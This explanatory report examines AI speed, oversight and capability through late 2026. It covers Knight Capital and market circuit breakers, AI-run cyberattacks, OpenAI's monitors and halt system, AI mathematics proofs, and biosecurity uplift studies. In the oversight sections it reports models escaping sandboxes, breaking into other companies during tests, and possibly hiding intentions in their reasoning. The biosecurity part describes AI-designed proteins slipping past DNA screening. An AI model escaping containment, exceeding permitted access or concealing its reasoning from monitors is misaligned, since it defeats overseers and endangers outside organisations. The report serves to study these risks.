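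The code split a customer's order into smaller ones and used a counter to detect when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter and did not retest the code. In late July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of eight servers and missed the eighth. The new software reused a switch that had once turned on the old code. When the market opened on 1 August, the switch started the old code on the eighth server, which kept sending orders because the counter no longer stopped it.

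In about 45 minutes, Knight Capital's trading system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight lost more than $460 million, about $10 million a minute.

Knight's staff had several chances to prevent this. Starting an hour and a half before the market opened, the firm's systems sent them 97 emails that pointed to the fault, but Knight had not designed the emails as alerts and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account. Their monitoring tool raised no alarms, did not display the firm's limits, and lagged when trading was heavy. Engineers then removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which started the old code on those servers as well. The controls that the SEC found missing included a simple comparison of the orders leaving the system with the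 orders entering it.

### Automatic trading halts

After the flash crash, regulators added automatic safeguards. A trial that began in June 2010 paused trading in a share if its price moved 10% or more within five minutes. The SEC approved a replacement, called "limit up-limit down", in May 2012. The agency's *Investor Bulletin* explains that this rule prevents trades outside a band around the share's average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes, according to the investor guide *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*. Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) describes halts for the whole market, which last 15 minutes after a fall of 7% or 13% and the rest of the day after a fall of 20%.

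Trading halts can themselves cause problems. On 24 August 2015, safeguards against a sell-off delayed the opening of nearly half the shares held by exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of shares that trade like a single share. Investors could not see what the funds were worth, and fund prices plunged, setting off 1,278 more halts, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. The SEC's study found that opening procedures and trading rules had made the day worse, according to The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*.

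Price limits also react only to prices, so they would not have caught Knight's fault in most of the 154 stocks it was trading by mistake. The SEC listed 37 of them whose prices moved by more than 10%.

### Attacks at machine speed

Unlike a malfunctioning trading program, people who attack computer networks try to avoid being stopped, and they have begun to hand most of the work to AI agents.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign by a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Anthropic's model Claude against about thirty organisations and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, and that people made perhaps four to six decisions in each campaign. At its busiest, Claude made several requests a second. Anthropic needed about ten days to work out the extent of the operation. The attackers also had trouble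 overseeing Claude, which sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so they had to check its results. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for others to verify the account.

The main cases of 2026 began in AI companies' own tests. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its sandbox, a closed environment for running untrusted programs. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed models reaching real organisations during tests. Anthropic's Claude hacked three companies, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. The UK's AI Security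 Institute separately found 19 instances of Anthropic and OpenAI models attempting attacks.

The 2025 campaign was misuse, because people chose the targets. The 2026 incidents are closer to misalignment, since the developers did not intend their models to enter other companies' systems. This difference matters less to a defender than how fast the models act. Hugging Face used another AI model in its defence, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) predicts that models will soon do most security work, including defence against other models. That may be the only way to keep up, but it leaves people watching while fast AI systems carry out both the attack and the defence.

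### Escalation before leaders can intervene

Armed forces face similar pressure to automate their responses, because the slower side may lose. Paul Scharre, who worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, described the danger as a "flash war" in his 2018 book *Army of None*. Each side keeps its software secret, so nobody can test beforehand how the two systems will react to each other. If one system mistakes a movement for an attack and the other retaliates, the fighting can escalate before any leader hears of it, and no institution can halt both armies the way a stock exchange can halt trading.

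Two cases show parts of this risk. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the system worked largely automatically and that the army had trained crews to trust its software. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had minutes to judge a satellite warning of American missiles and correctly reported a false alarm, which an automatic response would have given him no chance to do.

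No war is known to have started in this way, and there are good reasons to doubt that a large one would. Ships and troops take hours or days to move, and governments badly want to keep such decisions for themselves. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. The argument is strongest for missile defence and network attacks, where forces already have only seconds or minutes to respond. (What AI models choose in war games is a matter of their judgement rather than their speed.)

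### Why people miss rare errors

Slowing a system down gives people time to check it, but they may still check badly. In 1993 the psychologists Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh asked volunteers to run a simple flight simulation while an automatic system watched the engine gauges for faults. The volunteers had to catch any it missed. They caught about 82% of the system's failures when its reliability kept changing, but about 33% when its reliability stayed constant. Volunteers who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all of the failures, so complacency depends partly on what else people have to do.

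People are more likely to miss things that are rare, even when they have no machine to rely on. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search cluttered images for a particular kind of object, much as airport staff search luggage. The searchers missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. The miss rate rose partly because people give up sooner when they rarely find anything.

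Expertise only partly protects people from following a machine's wrong advice. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced group rated 82% correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced fell from 80% to about 20%. A 2025 trial in Pakistan by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues found a similar effect with a language model. Doctors trained in using AI scored about 14 percentage points lower on diagnosis when the researchers had planted errors in the AI's advice for half the cases than when all the advice was sound. Errors were common in both studies, so the results show how far people defer to a machine but provide little evidence of how they cope with one error in a thousand.

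Oversight looks less bleak in everyday use of agents. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users of its coding agent let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%, but the experienced users also interrupted it more often. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for signs of trouble, which is a sensible use of limited attention if the trouble is visible.

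How limited that attention is can be worked out. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions an hour and make one error per 1,000. At GPT-6 Astra's pace in the FrontierPhysics test, this would take about 90 copies. The agents make ten errors an hour. A reviewer who checks 60 randomly chosen actions an hour will meet an error, on average, once every

1/(60 × 0.001) ≈ 17 hours.

The agents make nearly 170 errors in that time. The reviewer has a 62% chance of seeing no errors in an eight-hour day. Checking everything would take 167 reviewers, and if they missed 30% of the errors, as Wolfe's searchers did, three errors an hour would still get through.

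Making the agents ten times as reliable cuts the errors to one an hour, but the reviewer then meets an error only once in 167 hours, or about once a month in a full-time job, and has even less reason to stay alert. If the agents instead become ten times as fast, the reviewer still meets an error every 17 hours, because that interval depends only on the error rate and the reviewer's pace, but ten times as many errors get past the reviewer in that time.

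### Safeguards that keep up

With the narrow automatic tools that Narayanan and Kapoor favour, people would not have to review each action. They cite the trading curbs that followed the flash crash as an example of regulation catching up. History mostly supports them. A five-second pause helped stop the fall in the E-mini, and a basic check on outgoing orders could have prevented most of Knight's losses.

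Markets are unusually easy to safeguard because a price is a single number that everyone can see, and a five-minute pause in trading does little harm. An agent that edits software or sends emails produces no such number, and a rule that stopped every unusual action would stop a lot of useful work. A narrow safeguard also covers only the failures its designers anticipated. Knight Capital, for example, had several checks on customers' orders before they reached its faulty system, but none that would stop the system itself.

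People have more time to correct a mistake when the action can be reversed. Exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades of the flash crash, and programmers can usually restore an earlier version of their code. A company can let agents act freely where it can undo the result and require approval elsewhere. This leaves far fewer actions to review, although somebody still has to sort the actions correctly and notice the errors that need undoing.

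Other AI systems can also do the first round of checking. Suppose a monitor flags 1% of the agents' actions, and those include 90% of the errors. The reviewer, still making 60 checks an hour, now finds 5.4 errors an hour instead of 0.06. The monitor misses one error an hour. If it is a model similar to the agents, with similar training, it may well miss the same subtle errors that a person would miss.

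### OpenAI's pauses and its 35-second halt

OpenAI tried most of these measures in 2026. In July, its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described pausing internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways the company's tests had missed. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. In August, it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold.

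OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine what the model did and the reasoning it wrote out. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. OpenAI aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false, they were expected to pause the activity. This is a good default because staff who are unsure have to stop the model rather than let it run.

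This did not prevent the next incident. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, discloses that a research model gained limited internet access and that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026) reports that an alert had also failed to trigger the expected stop.

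OpenAI responded with a central halt system of a kind Knight did not have. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system connects to every research job in which a model produces output, and stops that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The models also stop if the halt system itself fails.

But the 35 seconds start only after somebody decides to stop. Under the August targets, the alert and the decision could take an hour together. The agents in the earlier example would take 10,000 actions in that hour and about 100 more in the last 35 seconds. Knight's whole disaster took 45 minutes. Faster switches therefore help little unless detection and decisions also speed up. OpenAI has automated part of this process. The Japanese news report 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) notes that training now runs without an internet connection and that a job stops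 automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

The long pauses show a different kind of control, in which a company stops its most valuable work for weeks at considerable cost. They are evidence against the view that competition makes such pauses impossible. However, they were responses to incidents that had already happened.

### What a halt cannot reach

Stopping a model does not retrieve what it has already sent, including stolen data, and a program it left on another company's computers can keep running. Control Room covers only OpenAI's research systems. It cannot control a freely downloadable model on someone else's machines, or an attacker who does not want to stop.

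A halt also depends on detecting harm, and some harm leaves little evidence. A model's written reasoning helps only if it reflects what the model is doing. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research by Anthropic and others showing that it doesn't always. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in that reasoning. Small errors that look like good work are an even harder problem, because no single one would justify a halt.

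When nobody can reverse a harm or detect it in time, the remaining option is to establish beforehand that a run is safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It treats full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that other safety-critical industries use, as a long-term goal. It acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unfamiliar behaviour.

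## Generating ideas: novelty, quality and variety

Researchers who compare ideas look at their novelty, quality and variety. Novelty is how far an idea departs from what people have already thought of. Quality is how well it works when carried out. Variety is how much the ideas in a set differ from one another. An AI system can do well on one and badly on the others. For example, a hundred versions of one excellent idea have almost no variety. Novelty also depends on whose knowledge counts, because an idea that is new to the published literature may already be in somebody's unpublished notes.

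### How AI systems produce ideas

Language models learn from an enormous amount of text, and many of their ideas recombine it. Human creativity is somewhat similar. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden divided creativity into combining familiar ideas, exploring an existing way of thinking and transforming it. Li and Chen (2026) point out in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* that all of these build on what already exists. Models also learn from text in far more fields than any one person has read about, which should help them find combinations.

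A model can also simply try many times. If each attempt independently has a chance *p* of producing a good idea, the chance that *k* attempts include at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 5% chance of producing a good idea, ten independent attempts have a 40% chance of producing at least one, and a hundred have about a 99% chance. But somebody still has to pick out the good idea, so making many attempts works best when there is a verifier to check the results.

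Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses a language model to search for better computer programs. The model proposes changes to a program, and an automatic test scores each new version. The system keeps the best versions and shows them to the model, which proposes further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires. Such a search can succeed even when most of the model's proposals are bad, because rejecting them takes very little effort.

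The formula assumes that the attempts are independent. If a hundred attempts contain only five different ideas, the chance of a good one is 23% rather than 99%. It also assumes that every attempt has some chance of working, but *p* is close to zero for problems beyond a model's ability.

Checking ideas is harder outside mathematics and programming. Suppose a reviewer accepts 80% of good ideas and 20% of bad ones. If five out of a hundred ideas are good, the reviewer will accept four good ones and 19 bad ones, so only 17% of the accepted ideas will be good. Generating a thousand ideas instead gives the reviewer ten times as many to read and doesn't change that percentage. The alternative is to test the ideas properly, which takes months in many fields.

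### Research ideas before and after testing

In tests of everyday creativity, language models passed the average person several years ago. Karan Girotra and colleagues (2023) compared 200 ideas from GPT-4 for cheap student products with 200 from students at an elite university, and asked potential customers which they would buy. GPT-4 produced 35 of the 40 most popular ideas. In a study first released in 2024, Antoine Bellemare-Pépin and colleagues compared models with 100,000 people on a test that asks for ten words as unrelated as possible. The best models beat the average person, but the more creative half of the participants still outscored the models.

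People who say they would buy a product may not buy it, and naming unrelated words is very different from doing research. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) was the first large comparison of human and AI research ideas. The participants were 104 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Forty-nine wrote one idea each, for $300 and the chance of a $1,000 bonus, and 79 reviewed ideas (24 people did both).

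The AI system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from mid-2024. It wrote 4,000 short ideas on each topic, removed near-duplicates and ranked the rest by comparing them in pairs. A model then rewrote all the human and AI proposals in the same style. In a small test, experts did no better than chance at telling the rewritten human proposals from the AI ones.

The reviewers rated the AI ideas at 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas at 4.84. They also rated the AI ideas slightly less feasible, though the study was too small to be sure of that difference. Most of the experts came up with their idea for the study, and on average they ranked it near the middle of their own past ideas. The AI ideas were therefore rated more novel than the experts' ordinary ideas, but they were not compared with the experts' best.

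In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, the same team (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) then tested whether the ideas worked by randomly assigning 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ideas to 43 researchers. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out the ideas and wrote short papers on the results. Another set of expert reviewers scored the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

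| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

After testing, the overall score of the AI ideas fell by 1.98 points and that of the human ideas by 0.63. The difference between these drops is statistically significant, but the human ideas' final lead is not if each idea counts once. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their initial lead, but leaves open whether they were worse. Scores before and after testing were only weakly related for both groups, which suggests that experts can't tell much about an idea's quality by reading a proposal.

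The AI system had the same difficulty. It ranked its ideas by how the proposals read, which probably favoured ideas that sounded good. The researchers who carried out AI ideas also spent less time on them than those who carried out human ideas (94 hours against 113), although reviewers rated code quality the same for both groups.

The rules of the experiment may matter more, because participants could change details but not the core method, whereas researchers normally revise an idea as they learn. Li and Chen reconstructed eight real research projects and found that a specific result or paper prompted the decisive change to the idea in each one. A good researcher might have fixed some of the AI ideas, or dropped them in the first week. Properly testing a hundred ideas, at 103 hours each, would take one person about five years of full-time work.

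Today's agents can run experiments and revise their own ideas, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not do in these studies. But judging ideas by their text is still unreliable. In a blind test with 26 pairs of ideas, Li and Chen compared the version that researchers had carried out with an untested rewrite. A judge reading only the final text preferred the untested rewrite in ten pairs, and access to the literature did not prevent this. The strongest evidence on 2026 models comes from fields where nobody has to judge ideas by their text.

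### Mathematics in the autumn of 2026

In October and November 2026, AI systems solved several of the most famous open problems in mathematics and computer science. On 6 October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, no fast method can beat the standard approximations even slightly, unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), released on 27 October, refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how quickly a basic logic problem gets harder as it grows.

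Four more results followed within five days in November. On the 20th, a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. On the 23rd, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture open since the late 1970s. The proofs show that computing the permanent of a grid of numbers, a simple-looking quantity, takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications. In *VP ≠ VNP* (November 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called this the year's most important result in complexity theory "for now".

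On the 24th OpenAI released an algorithm for linear programming, which means finding the best plan under a set of linear constraints. The number of arithmetic steps the algorithm takes does not depend on how many digits the input numbers have. Finding such an algorithm was one of the two big open problems in the field, according to *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026) by Sophie Huiberts, who works on optimisation, and OpenAI solved the other on the same day.

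The 3SUM result of early October is the best example of where such ideas come from. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. For a list of *n* numbers, the textbook method takes a number of steps proportional to *n*². A related problem, finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, takes about *n*³. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes a draft from two years earlier. According to the draft, it was widely believed that nobody could lower these exponents, though the evidence was mostly that many people had tried and failed.

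*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents a result found by an internal Anthropic model, which lowered the exponent for 3SUM from 2 to 1.9992 and the exponent for APSP from 3 to 2.9995. For a list of a million numbers, the lower 3SUM exponent would by itself save about 1% of the steps, but the algorithm's overheads are enormous, so it has no practical use yet. The result matters because researchers had used the old exponents to argue that dozens of other problems were hard.

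The new step is about multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying a tall, thin grid with *N* rows and *D* columns by a short, wide one with *D* rows and *N* columns gives a grid with *N*² entries, each of which takes about *D* multiplications to compute directly. If someone needs only *N*²/√*D* of the entries, computing them one by one takes about *N*²√*D* steps. Don Coppersmith's 1982 method takes roughly *N*² steps, but it computes every entry.

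Coppersmith's method splits the job into smaller and smaller jobs, like the branches of a tree. Claude's algorithm skips every branch that no needed entry uses. Each entry uses many branches, but the entries share most of them, so the algorithm can skip enough to reduce the number of steps to about *N*²/*D*^0.063 when *D* is small enough compared with *N*.

Computer scientists had already worked out how to translate 3SUM and the shortest-routes problem into a matrix problem of this kind. They intended the translations as evidence that the matrix problem was hard. When it proved easier than expected, the same translations gave faster algorithms for all the problems linked to it.

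Claude found the algorithm in a single session of 16 million tokens without human input. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified it, removed its reliance on random choices and replaced the model's translation with published ones. They also extended it to related problems and wrote an explanation that non-specialists can follow.

Vassilevska Williams and a student, Shyan Akmal, had come close before. They tried the same approach with other algebraic identities but set it aside in 2023. After seeing Claude's proof, Vassilevska Williams gave their old notes to two public models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, along with Coppersmith's paper and a paper containing related conjectures. Both models refuted the conjectures in under half an hour, and each found the algorithm needed for 3SUM after one more prompt. Without the notes, both failed in all three attempts.

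This was a small test, with one run per model when the models had the notes. Every run also included a large hint, since Vassilevska Williams knew by then that Coppersmith's paper contained the right identity. Still, the test suggests that the public models could finish the idea but not start it, while the stronger internal model could do both. Not all of the autumn's proofs built so directly on existing work. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said that the proof of the conjecture introduces a completely new construction.

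### Correct proofs that nobody understands

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how useful a verifier can be. Levent Alpöge found the proof with Claude and released it as 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Alpöge steered the work towards an approach that had already succeeded in a simpler setting, and Claude supplied much of what followed. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into one very hard estimate about prime numbers and two well-understood steps that derive the hypothesis from it.

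In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct within a day. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code. Two tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis and not a subtly different one, and several independently written programs accepted every step. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) got the same result on a university's computers.

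None of these checks required anyone to understand the proof. An ordinary written version would run to about 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). The Association for Human Mathematics objected in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human could claim to understand such a document or take responsibility for it. The objection matters even though the proof is correct, because mathematicians want a proof to teach them something they can use elsewhere. By that measure, the proof's quality is still uncertain.

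People may eventually understand these proofs. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, cut the proof to about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide, also with AI help, but as of late November it still relied on thirteen statements that it did not itself prove. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have already made sense of an earlier AI proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis. Anthropic's 3-SAT paper has a label to track human understanding, which currently reads "Human understanding: some parts".

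*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk for decades. He notes that a week earlier forecasters had expected a proof in 2035, and he expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". If he is right, how far the success spreads will depend on how many other fields can build good tests.

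### The disputed enzyme discovery

Biology has fewer quick tests. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists use to edit genes. The search took roughly 20,000 agent-hours, equivalent to ten years of full-time work for one person. A search like this can show that a system looks unusual, but finding out what it does takes laboratory work, and in early October nobody yet knew what the new system does.

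The dispute is about whether the discovery was new. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, complained that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse anyone of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026) reports Anthropic's reply that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team has no access to them.

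Both sides could be telling the truth. Groups that search the same databases with similar methods often find the same thing. If that happened here, the agents made a real discovery but were not the first to make it. Settling the matter would require a full record of the agents' instructions and the information that reached them, because no program can confirm that an idea is original the way Lean can confirm that a proof is correct.

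### Whether AI makes ideas more alike

In the 2024 study, Si and colleagues had a model generate 4,000 ideas on each topic. Although they showed it the titles of its earlier ideas and told it not to repeat them, they found that only about 5% of the ideas were not near-duplicates of others. That still left about 200 distinct ideas per topic, far more than any of the human participants would have written.

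Repetition matters more when many people ask the same model. Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch (2025) reanalysed experiments in which people brainstormed with or without ChatGPT. In one task, people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Among those who used ChatGPT, 94% of the ideas overlapped with somebody else's, while every idea from those who worked without it was unique. Nine of the ChatGPT users gave their toy the same name, "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

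AI-generated ideas can improve each person's work while making the group's work less varied. In an experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024), about 300 people wrote very short stories, some of them with story ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more novel and better written, and the least creative writers gained the most. But the AI-assisted stories were also more similar to one another, which no writer could have noticed from their own work.

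Switching to another company's model may not add much variety. Liwei Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and nearly all the answers described time as either a river or a weaver. One likely cause is the training that makes models helpful, since it rewards the kinds of answer that most people like. Vishakh Padmakumar and He He (2023) found that people's essays became more alike when they wrote with a model trained on human feedback, but not when they wrote with the version before that training.

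The narrowing depends partly on how people use the models. Meincke, Terwiesch and Ethan Mollick (2024) tried 35 ways of prompting GPT-4 for ideas for student products. When they told it to list short ideas first, then make them bolder and more different, and then write them up, the set was almost as varied as one from a group of students. Most people don't prompt this way, and all of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so they are good evidence that users get similar ideas by default but weaker evidence that this limit will last.

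How much sameness matters depends on the purpose. A company that needs one good product name loses little if other companies brainstorm similar lists, unless it picks the same name as a competitor. A scientific field loses more, because it relies on different groups trying different approaches. Vassilevska Williams and Akmal had the right approach to 3SUM but tried it on the wrong identities. If everyone had asked the same public model, whose output in one run expressed doubt that this approach could lead to a refutation, the field might have dropped it.

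### Choosing a question

The famous proofs of autumn 2026 all answered questions that people had asked. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, and Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002. Much less is known about whether AI systems can choose good questions themselves, though METR's failure to get useful test designs from them is a discouraging sign. In Li and Chen's model of the research process, which they propose as a basis for future research agents, the researcher supplies the question at the start.

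Asking good questions is hard to practise because there is no verifier for them. A question's value may take decades to appear, and it depends on what other people do with the answer. In complexity theory, the number of other problems that depend on a question can partly substitute for a verifier. The draft on Computational Complexity counts 15 to 20 problems whose difficulty is tied to that of 3SUM. An AI system could look for such links, but people added most of the links to 3SUM long after somebody had found the problem interesting.

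New results also lead to new questions. Alman and Vassilevska Williams end their paper with a list of them, including whether a computer can tell in fewer than about *n*² steps if any three of *n* points lie on a straight line. A model that produces results quickly will come across many such questions, and may get better at recognising the promising ones.

The 3SUM session is the closest thing to a counterexample. An Anthropic employee had asked Claude to check and improve some cryptographic constructions, and it solved a far more important problem instead. The new problem was related to the task, though, because the constructions are secure only if a close relative of 3SUM is hard. Looking for a faster way to solve that relative was a natural way to test them. Claude first found a faster method for typical cases and then extended it to the hardest ones.

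## Risks from machine-generated ideas

The kind of AI system that found a faster algorithm for 3SUM could also look for a new weapon, a flaw in a program or a better way to train AI. How soon such an idea could do harm depends largely on how easily someone can test it. A hacker can try out a suspected software flaw in minutes. An AI company can often test a new training method in days or weeks, if it has enough computing power. Testing a biological idea requires laboratory work, which takes skill, materials and time.

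### Help with known biological methods

AI could help people carry out methods specialists already know, or it could invent something specialists could not. The best evidence on known methods is an uplift study by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They worked alone and got safety training but no laboratory instructions. The researchers randomly assigned half to use only the internet and half to also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

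Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group succeeded more often on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, but no difference was statistically significant in the main analysis. People with AI tended to get further before they failed. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

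So few people finished that the trial could have detected only a very large effect. Reliably detecting a doubling from 6.6% would have taken roughly 300 people in each group. The trial is therefore good evidence that the models of 2025 did not give beginners the skills of a virologist, but weak evidence about smaller effects.

It also provides little evidence about trained people, who can recognise a wrong answer and already know how to handle the equipment. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models could support the development of biological weapons. Nobody has published a trial of this size with trained people.

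### New weapons

AI-designed proteins could get past DNA screening. Companies that make DNA to order check each order against a list of known hazards, but AI can design proteins that look different from a listed one and might do the same thing. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues tested this in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025). They used AI to generate tens of thousands of altered versions of 72 proteins of concern, entirely on computers, and ran them through four screening programs. The programs missed many of them, but after software updates they caught on average about 97% of the versions that seemed most likely to work.

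The researchers made none of these proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been dangerous. Before publishing, they gave the screening developers time to respond. The updates help detect variations on known hazards, but a design unrelated to anything on the list would be much harder to recognise.

Anthropic uses separate thresholds for known and novel weapons. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model at the lower threshold, CB-1, can meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if it can in effect replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had passed CB-1 but not CB-2, and in November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not passed CB-2 either.

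*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes evidence from teams that worked with the model on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. In each, at least 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overestimate how new minor variations were.

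This resembles what Si and colleagues found with research ideas, which looked better on paper than they proved to be when tested. In weapons work, that weakness protects people, but it is not a reliable safeguard, because drug researchers want models without it and developers are trying to remove it. The feasibility scores are also judgements of written reports, and in Si's experiments such judgements were poor predictors of test results, so a plan that graders consider unworkable might work.

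Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision but complained that the company had not made clear what score would have crossed the threshold. He also doubted that tests showing a modest improvement each time would give warning of a sudden jump. His doubt seems justified, because if the main obstacle is a model's poor judgement about which ideas will work, a single improvement in training could remove it for many kinds of work at once.

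### Finding software flaws faster than people fix them

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview so they could search their own software for security flaws. They had found more than 10,000 flaws by early June (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). By October the project had verified at least 129,000 (The Hacker News, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams*).

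Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic keeps a public record of flaws it has found in open-source software, whose code anyone can read. Garrity (2026) counted the entries in September for VulnCheck, a security company, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Garrity repeated the count in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

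| Anthropic's open-source findings | Early September | Early November |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |

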